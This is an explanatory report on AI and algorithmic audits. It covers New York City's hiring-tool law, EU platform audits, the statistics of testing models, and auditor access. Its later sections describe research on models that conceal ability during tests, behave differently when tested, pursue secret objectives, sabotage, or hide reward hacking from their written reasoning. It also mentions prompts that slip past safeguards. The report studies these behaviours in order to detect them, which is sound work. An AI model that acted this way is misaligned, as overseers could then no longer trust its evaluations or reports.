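In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse or restaurant staff.

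These numbers may not reflect mass disobedience, because the city's rules cover only some uses of a tool. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's CV score a weight of 40%, and a recruiter's rating and a skills test 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that gives the same score 49% and the recruiter's rating 51% doesn't, even though the tool has more influence there.

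Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and candidates have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt.

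Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The website search would have produced the same results whether 14 of the 267 employers used covered tools and all of them complied, or 140 used them and only one in ten complied. An employer with no visible audit may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look.

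An employer that hasn't published an audit may also have one and be withholding it. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum penalty for a year of daily violations is about $547,500. A discrimination case could cost an employer much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiff, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the city's fine.

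This would explain why the published results looked so good. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These findings can both be true. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so the nine low ones could have been spread across most of them. In both studies, the employers with the worst results had the strongest reason to stay out of the sample.

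### What the published audits contain

Some published audits contain very little evidence. An auditor may use invented "test data" if the employer does not have enough real records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated applicant scores, so the ratios did not measure how the tool treats people. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues about a client that had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women.

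Even real data may come from other employers. The rules let employers pool their records if they use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. If the CV vendor pools 50,000 applications from ten employers and one of them contributed 500, that employer supplied only 1% of the data. It could use a much harsher cut-off than the others without visibly changing the ratio.

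The rules also leave the auditor a lot of choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision around it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

### How the city enforced the law

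In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

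Those 17 show that the DCWP missed problems in documents it had. They do not give a violation rate for the city, because the review covered only 32 companies, all of which had published audits, and left out the companies that had published nothing, where the more serious violations would be.

The DCWP received very few complaints during those two years, as one would expect, because a rejected applicant does not know how much weight the employer gave to a score and so cannot know whether the law required an audit. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, describe the city's response to the Comptroller in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints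 and more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

The refusal probably matters more than the ten acceptances, because a better complaints system will not help much if applicants cannot tell what to complain about. The extent of the DCWP's powers is also unclear. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, while Wright and colleagues wrote that it gives the DCWP no proactive investigatory powers.

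### What changed in 2026

The political climate changed more than the law did in 2026. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the same basic duties in August: a yearly audit, a published summary and notice to candidates. A separate law, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

The DCWP also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Law firms have a commercial reason to predict tougher enforcement, but the new division could at least look for employers that have never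 published an audit.

According to Cunningham and Witt, Connecticut's new law on automated employment tools borrows from New York's but drops the audit requirement. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. A court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias, so employers will still have some reason to test.

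New York's law may have discouraged some employers from using AI hiring tools, an effect that a count of audits would not show. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had backed away from the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law requires no bias figures for human recruiters, who may be more or less fair than the software.

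### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also explain how their recommender systems choose what people see, and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user.

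Every year, the platform hires and pays an outside auditor to examine whether it has met all its obligations under the Act. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. Big accounting firms have done some of the audits. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. By contrast, when Groves and colleagues did their interviews, the large consulting firms had left audits under the New York law to smaller specialists.

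Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the provision that requires any opinion other than "positive" to include recommendations and a timetable. The platform must then take the necessary measures to carry out those recommendations, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025). An employer in New York has no such duty after a bad audit result.

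Under the Commission's audit rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a single lapse in its advertising records gets the same overall opinion as one that has failed twenty duties. Readers who want to compare platforms have to compare the conclusions on each duty.

The auditors plan their work with a method from financial auditing. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the Commission's draft rules required them to consider three kinds of risk. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform would break a rule if it had no safeguards, control risk is the chance that its safeguards miss the failure, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. In the simplest version, the auditor multiplies the three. If a platform changes its recommender every week, the inherent risk might be 40%. With a control risk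 of 25% and a detection risk of 20%, the chance of an unnoticed failure is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 2%. The auditor can lower only the detection risk, by testing more. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody yet has the decades of experience with recommender systems that accountants rely on for their estimates.

### What researchers criticise

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four of them, on platforms run by Meta and TikTok, and argues for strengthening compliance by auditing the algorithms themselves. One of the duties it considers is offering an option to switch off profiling.

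One auditor could confirm that the setting to turn off profiling exists, read the engineers' description of it and interview the person in charge. Another could create two test accounts, use one to watch football and the other to watch diet videos, and then turn profiling off on both. If the second account still gets mostly diet videos, the setting does not work. Either method could lead to a positive conclusion about the duty, but only the second tests whether the setting works.

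Sampling is another weak point. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how auditors could sample content and have lawyers analyse it. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, an auditor would need a random sample of about 3,000 posts for a 95% chance of finding one, and a lawyer would have to judge each post, sometimes under the laws of several countries. An audit that looks only at the platform's moderation procedures is much cheaper, but it doesn't measure how much illegal content users see.

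The DSA has the same problem as NIST's "valid and reliable", because it sets no threshold for some of its central duties. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a 15% cut in the time teenagers spend on harmful videos is effective.

The public also sees less of the audit reports than the Commission does, because platforms publish non-confidential versions. Pinterest's published 2024 audit, for example, has redactions. The Commission can investigate further and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included misleading users with its blue check marks. It had opened that case two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit, so the largest early penalty began with the regulator's own work.

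### Bad methods and bad laws

The two regimes differ in almost every choice a legislature has to make about an audit.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that decide their tool meets the city's definition | Platforms and search engines that the Commission designates by number of users |
| What the auditor examines | Differences in outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with all the platform's duties under the Act |
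| Criteria | A precise formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, many of them without a threshold |
| After a bad result | The employer publishes it and may continue | The platform must act on the auditor's recommendations |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website, with no central collection | A public version of the report, with confidential details removed |
| Enforcement | A city agency that relies mainly on complaints | The Commission, with its own investigations and large fines |

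Some of New York's failures come from the audit method. The median measure, the treatment of small groups, the missing data and the random test scores would mislead readers even if every employer complied. Auditors could fix much of this, because the rules set only a minimum. An auditor could calculate the ratio at the employer's real cut-off, show a range where data is missing, and refuse to audit a tool that assigns scores at random. But an employer that needs only the minimum has little reason to pay for more, so the city would probably have to change the rules.

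The other failures come from the law's design, so better statistics would not fix them. Employers decide whether they are covered, face more legal risk if they publish a bad result than if they hide it, and answer to an agency that waits for complaints. Wright and colleagues propose defining the covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer gives the score. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using the tool, and would have the agency publish all audits in one place. With both changes, a missing audit would become evidence of a violation. A pass mark would give the results more force, but vendors might then adjust their tools only enough to pass, for example to score 0.81 if the mark were 0.8.

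The DSA avoids most of these design faults, but its main weaknesses are in the criteria and the tests. The Illinois audit law, which also selects companies by size, will probably share those weaknesses.

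## How much can an auditor establish about a model that no one can fully explain?

An auditor of a large AI model may have clear criteria, honest records and a cooperative developer, and still be unable to work out why the model behaves as it does. The developer usually can't either. Auditors therefore depend mostly on testing. Tests can set an upper limit on how often a model fails in a particular use, but they can't show that it never fails. Researchers have built tools for examining models' internal workings. So far these have given auditors some useful leads, but little evidence that could support an audit opinion.

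### Opacity and secrecy

An older CV-screening program might contain a line of code that rejects anyone with less than two years' experience. An auditor who reads the code can find that rule, ask whether it is lawful, and know that it applies to every applicant. A large language model's behaviour comes instead from its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the outputs score well. Nobody chooses these numbers individually, and usually no single one corresponds to a rule about experience.

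Anyone can download Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with about 27 billion parameters. Someone who read one parameter per second would need more than 850 years to finish, and would still not know how the model treats CVs.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. A developer may withhold the parameters, the training data or the results of tests that went badly. A law or contract could require the developer to disclose all of these, but the model would still be just as hard to explain.

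An experiment in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. The researchers gave Gemma a short script containing a function that, with the inputs in the example, returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The script called the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused the mistake. Nothing about the model was secret, yet the researchers had to find the cause by experiment.

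### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, and an auditor tests it *n* times on cases drawn at random from real use. Each test is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants to know the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

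(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. For a model used ten million times a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero. The auditor knows only that if it were above 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in the tests would have been less than one in twenty.

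| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To show that failures happen no more than once a day, the auditor would need 30 million tests without a failure, which equals three days of real use. A person or an automated system would also have to judge every answer. If the judge missed half of the failures, the auditor could show only that they happen no more than twice a day.

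One failure among the 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the developer fixes the fault and the model then passes all 3,000 of the same tests, the bound does not drop back to one in 1,000, because the developer has now adjusted the model to those tests. The auditor needs 3,000 new tests to establish that bound.

### When the tests mislead

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they often don't. If only 30 of the 3,000 test CVs come from applicants with foreign degrees, a test with no failures still allows a failure rate of up to about 10% for that group. Real use also changes, for example when an employer starts using a tool for a new type of job.

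Random tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves when people deliberately look for failures. Suppose one prompt in a million is worded in a way that gets past a safeguard. If ordinary users send ten million prompts a day, they will use such a wording about ten times, and 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker can try variations until one works, then post it online for thousands of others to copy. Auditors therefore need red-teaming as well. Instead of a failure rate, they should report how hard they tried, for example that four specialists spent two weeks and found no way through.

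A bound established for one version of a model doesn't carry over to an updated version unless somebody can show that the change was irrelevant. That is hard to show for an opaque model without testing it again.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The auditor's sample then doesn't represent how the model behaves in public use, and a larger sample doesn't help if the model detects the additional tests too.

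The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect one version of this problem, in which a model conceals some of its ability during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of auditors to judge which of five models did this. In the first round, the team classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not concealing ability. After gaining more access, it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average, though one team and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

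### Right once and right every time

Even a representative test can make a model look better than it is if the auditor asks each question only once. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in wording or detail. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a single answer was right and how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times.

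The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers had to be right. The gap was often much wider across all 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 91.2% on single tries and 63.0% when all sixteen answers had to be right.

An auditor can't use a model's score on single tries to calculate how often it will get all sixteen tries at a question right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right on about 70% of questions. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

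This clustering also weakens the 3/*n* bound. Suppose an auditor reaches 3,000 tests by asking 500 questions six times each. If the model tends to get a question either right every time or wrong every time, the repeats add little information. The bound is then closer to 3/500, which allows 60,000 failures a day instead of 10,000. Asking only one version of each question is also risky, because among the 12 best models, most groups with any errors had them in just one of the four questions.

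These scores overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of a sample correctly. The benchmark is more useful for showing where to test than for estimating failure rates. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so an auditor of the CV-scoring tool should test scanned CVs separately from typed ones.

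Most of these models can also be set to spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the sixteen-answer measure at its highest setting but 35.3% at a low one. A company that lowers this setting to save money could make its product much less reliable without changing the model's version number, so an audit report should record the setting too.

### The search for a planted objective

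Some auditors try to find out what produces a model's outputs, rather than examining only the outputs themselves. It is hard to know whether their methods work, because nobody has a list of a real model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors can find it.

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was to get high scores from the automatic scorers that developers use in training, including by producing the odd features they reward, even where this made the model's answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

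The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the parameters themselves helped, because the three successful teams also had the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up Anthropic published in July 2025, gives some indication. It describes an AI auditor that succeeded at the same task in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal computations, were both important to its success.

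Anthropic later tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an AI auditor correctly identified three saboteurs and two harmless models. The AI auditor alone found only one of the saboteurs. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this was a fairly easy test.

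In September 2026 Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had not alerted it to the misalignment behind that year's security-test incidents. This is consistent with the January result, which measured how well the audit catches deliberate sabotage, whereas Anthropic described the models in the incidents as reckless in pursuing their tasks. An audit that is good at finding the faults its designers planted can still miss a kind they didn't think of.

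### How much the tools help

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare auditing tools on many models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One such behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. An AI auditor investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

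With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them. Tools that read or change a model's internal computations helped on some of the easier models, but on the models trained most strongly against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with them on average. Some tools produced so much noise that the auditor chased false leads and neglected questions that would have worked.

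Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor who gave a client ten different theories would not have reached a conclusion.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined what such tools add when a model's own explanations can't be trusted. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions based on one to four of the ten facts in each case. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited the wrong facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

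When the model's explanations were truthful, asking the model to explain its decisions worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that estimate how much each fact in the input affects the decision raised the auditor's accuracy, but only by three to five percentage points. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know in advance whether its explanations are truthful.

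Planted faults may even make the tools look better than they are. Training a model to have one strange habit often leaves a conspicuous trace, such as internal activity about a subject that the prompt never mentions. Karvonen and colleagues studied habits that nobody had planted, like Gemma's mistake with the random numbers. An AI system read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier experiments with planted faults did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The negative result is more convincing because Karvonen had led earlier work on one of the tools.

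*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise reports that current tools do not clearly help AI investigators, but it bases this on Karvonen's work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a new method that brings out hidden behaviours by retraining a model slightly on a small set of examples. The method has worked in controlled settings, but its inventors have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

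The more dependable method in Karvonen's study was to change the prompt and count the results. This generalises the paired-CV test, and a full investigation of one behaviour costs about one or two dollars. The method only works when the auditor can make the relevant change, and no edit to a prompt can cleanly settle whether an unspoken suspicion influenced a model's answer. Auditors most need interpretability tools for questions like this, where it is also hardest to check whether the tools are right.

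### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out factors that affected the answer, even though it can look to an auditor like a record of how the model made its decision. Training can make these omissions worse.

Google found an example in a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The problem was reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

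Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The model would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end. An auditor who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have reported a drop of about 10%.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change. An auditor who wants to use a model's written reasoning should ask for the training records, because an auditor can't tell from the text alone whether training has distorted it.

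Even then, the auditor may lack a suitable test. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to have unusually strong control over what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

A model's written reasoning is still worth reading because it can contain evidence of a problem. If the CV tool writes that an applicant "is probably over 50" and then lowers the score, the auditor has a specific lead to investigate. The auditor learns much less from finding no such sentence in 10,000 records, since the tool may be using age without mentioning it.

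### What an auditor can put in an opinion

The evidence can support a firm opinion on a narrow claim about the model's behaviour. For the CV-scoring tool, an auditor could state that in 3,000 applications drawn at random from those received in March, the tool never revealed one applicant's details to another. The auditor would name the version and settings tested, and conclude with 95% confidence that the tool reveals such details in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar applications. The auditor could not state that the tool will never leak data, or that it ranks applicants for the right reasons.

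Interpretability findings are more useful as leads. If a tool suggests that the CV scorer responds to applicants' postcodes, the auditor can change the postcodes, see whether the scores move, and base the opinion on that experiment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) proposes similar discipline for tools that translate a model's internal state into plain English. Reports of these translations should state how often the tool makes things up, as far as anyone can check, and label untested readings as hypotheses, so that readers don't mistake fluent wording for accuracy.

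A search that finds nothing is harder to report. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a method that detects such faults 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench. If the method finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the chance of a fault falls only to about 10%. With the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models, about 22%, it falls only to about 16%. An opinion that "we found no hidden objective" is therefore of little use unless the auditor also reports how often the same methods find one that is there.

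Auditors could measure this. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for medical models. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw in the outputs of models trained on real patient data. They showed an AI auditor only the predictions, and fixed the rules for judging its report before the first run. A company choosing between audit firms could ask each for its results on a similar test, including how often it reported flaws in a sound model.

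### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Certification doesn't require a complete explanation of how a technology works, and requiring one only for AI would set a higher bar for it than for other technologies. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and no single engineer understands every part of an airliner. But medicine and aviation have substitutes for a complete explanation, and most of these are weaker or missing in AI.

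Drug trials follow the same arithmetic as tests of AI models. If a side effect affects one patient in 2,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 22% chance of missing it. Regulators can accept this risk because the molecule stays the same after approval, and the label specifies who should take it and at what dose. Doctors and manufacturers report later harms, and the regulator can withdraw the drug. Patients also don't try thousands of variations on a pill to find a dangerous one.

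Aviation regulators set a much stricter target, expecting a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers rely on calculations based on parts they understand well, and on backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

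AI developers can also add backups, such as a second model that checks the first. But multiplying the two models' failure rates gives the chance that both fail only if their failures are independent. In one group of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, even though they came from three competing companies. A second model may therefore share the first model's errors and fail to catch them.

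The comparison does support certifying some AI products the way regulators approve drugs, where approval covers one version for one stated use and carries a duty to report later failures. The CV-scoring tool could meet those conditions if the employer used it only for customer-service jobs. A general-purpose model is much harder to certify, because people use it for almost anything and its developer keeps changing it. For such models, audits after release may matter more than the one before. Diakopoulos notes that these audits can be continuous and can examine how a system has behaved. They also give the auditor a sample of real use, which the auditor could only guess at before release.

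## How much access do auditors need, and how much have AI developers given them?

An auditor can test only what the developer gives access to. In early 2024, outside reviewers of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read the answers. By late 2026, some were reading internal documents and interviewing staff, and at Anthropic some were starting to work with almost as much access as an employee. Developers still set most of the terms, and readers of the published reviews often cannot see the evidence behind the conclusions.

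### The kinds of access

Later proposals build on the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes three depths of access to the model itself (black-box, grey-box and white-box) from "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and uses the model.

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. This is enough to check whether the CV-scoring tool gives the same score when only the applicant's name changes. But the auditor can't tell whether the model itself behaves well or a separate filter is catching its bad answers. If the vendor later removes the filter to make the tool faster, the earlier results no longer apply.

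Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer. Suppose the tool answers "interview" or "reject", and would reject a particular excellent applicant once in every 1,000 tries. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of catching this, while one who can read the probabilities sees the 0.1% chance of rejection on the first try. The probabilities therefore let the auditor check a claim that the tool's decisions are stable, but they don't show whether a little retraining would change those decisions.

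White-box access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including its parameters and its computations on each input, and retrain it. The auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how each small change in the input would affect the output, and use them to find inputs that make the model fail. An auditor with only black-box access has to find such inputs by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 started with white-box access to other models. Researchers developed them on open models, whose parameters anyone could read, and then found that they also worked on the two closed models.

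Retraining lets an auditor check a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that has only learned to refuse may regain the ability after training on a few examples. However, an auditor can't learn from the model's parameters who approved its release or whether anyone ignored a warning.

To check a vendor's claim that it tested every release for bias, or that no test questions leaked into the training data, an auditor needs outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documents, logs and staff. This access does not show how a model that screens CVs will treat a kind of CV that nobody has tried, and the documents contain only what someone chose to write down.

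An auditor usually needs several kinds of access at once. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, for example, the successful teams had both the model's parameters and its training data.

### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known voluntary outside audits involved black-box access and a few documents, such as model cards, which are short descriptions of models. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example.

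*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box tests as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because they show how the system would behave in practice and partly because they carry less security risk than deeper access. Auditors may still need more than this minimum, but the paper leaves open when they do.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access partly because they hoped interpretability tools would let auditors give stronger assurances. That argument is now weaker, because the best tool in the AuditBench comparison worked without looking inside the model. The case for white-box access now depends more on letting auditors retrain the model and run stronger attacks on it. Models' written reasoning has also become a source of evidence since 2024, but developers often show users only a summary, so auditors who want the full text have to ask for it.

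The timing of access has also become a bigger issue. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Those risks also depend on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model does not cover. The attack on Hugging Face happened well before the models responsible were released, so testing the final version could not have prevented it. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the incident supports its argument.

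### AVERI's assurance levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much investigation it is based on. A proposal from AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) by Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level requires more access and less trust in the company.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems and matches best practice as of January 2026, when the proposal appeared. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. This is the proposal's near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are more distant because the auditor would have to rule out serious deception by the company. At level 4, verification would be continuous and have to withstand a determined attempt to mislead the auditor.

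A developer might claim that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. For a level 1 audit, the auditor might only need to read a description of the monitoring system and try the system on some examples. A level 2 auditor might compare the developer's list of agents with the monitoring logs and question the engineers. At the top levels, the auditor would have to consider that the developer might have left agents off the list or edited the logs. The auditor would then need records the developer could not have altered, perhaps from equipment the auditor installed.

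These labels would make audits easier to compare and would discourage companies from presenting two weeks of testing as a full investigation. But they describe the audit rather than the company's safety, so a careless developer could advertise a level 2 audit even if the resulting report was damning.

### Anthropic's proposal for evaluators

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government. The framework would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator.

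The evaluator would receive the latest risk report without redactions, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the report's information was adequate, its analysis rigorous, and the redactions in the public version appropriate, and say whether it disagreed with any key claim. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including about the company's conduct during the review.

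Under one of the enforcement options in Anthropic's proposal, an agency could seek remedies if the evaluator had too little time or access. But an unredacted risk report is still the company's own account. The proposal does not list training data, raw logs or model parameters among the things an evaluator must receive, and people could disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" answer.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what this kind of access can add. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which reviewed the report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's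 indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report's wording was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean that the threshold was still far off. Correcting that impression required a reviewer who had the private version and permission to discuss it.

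Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports. It had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Tests before release

METR has the longest public record of this work. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. Most of these projects are evaluations, or reviews of a company's own report, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

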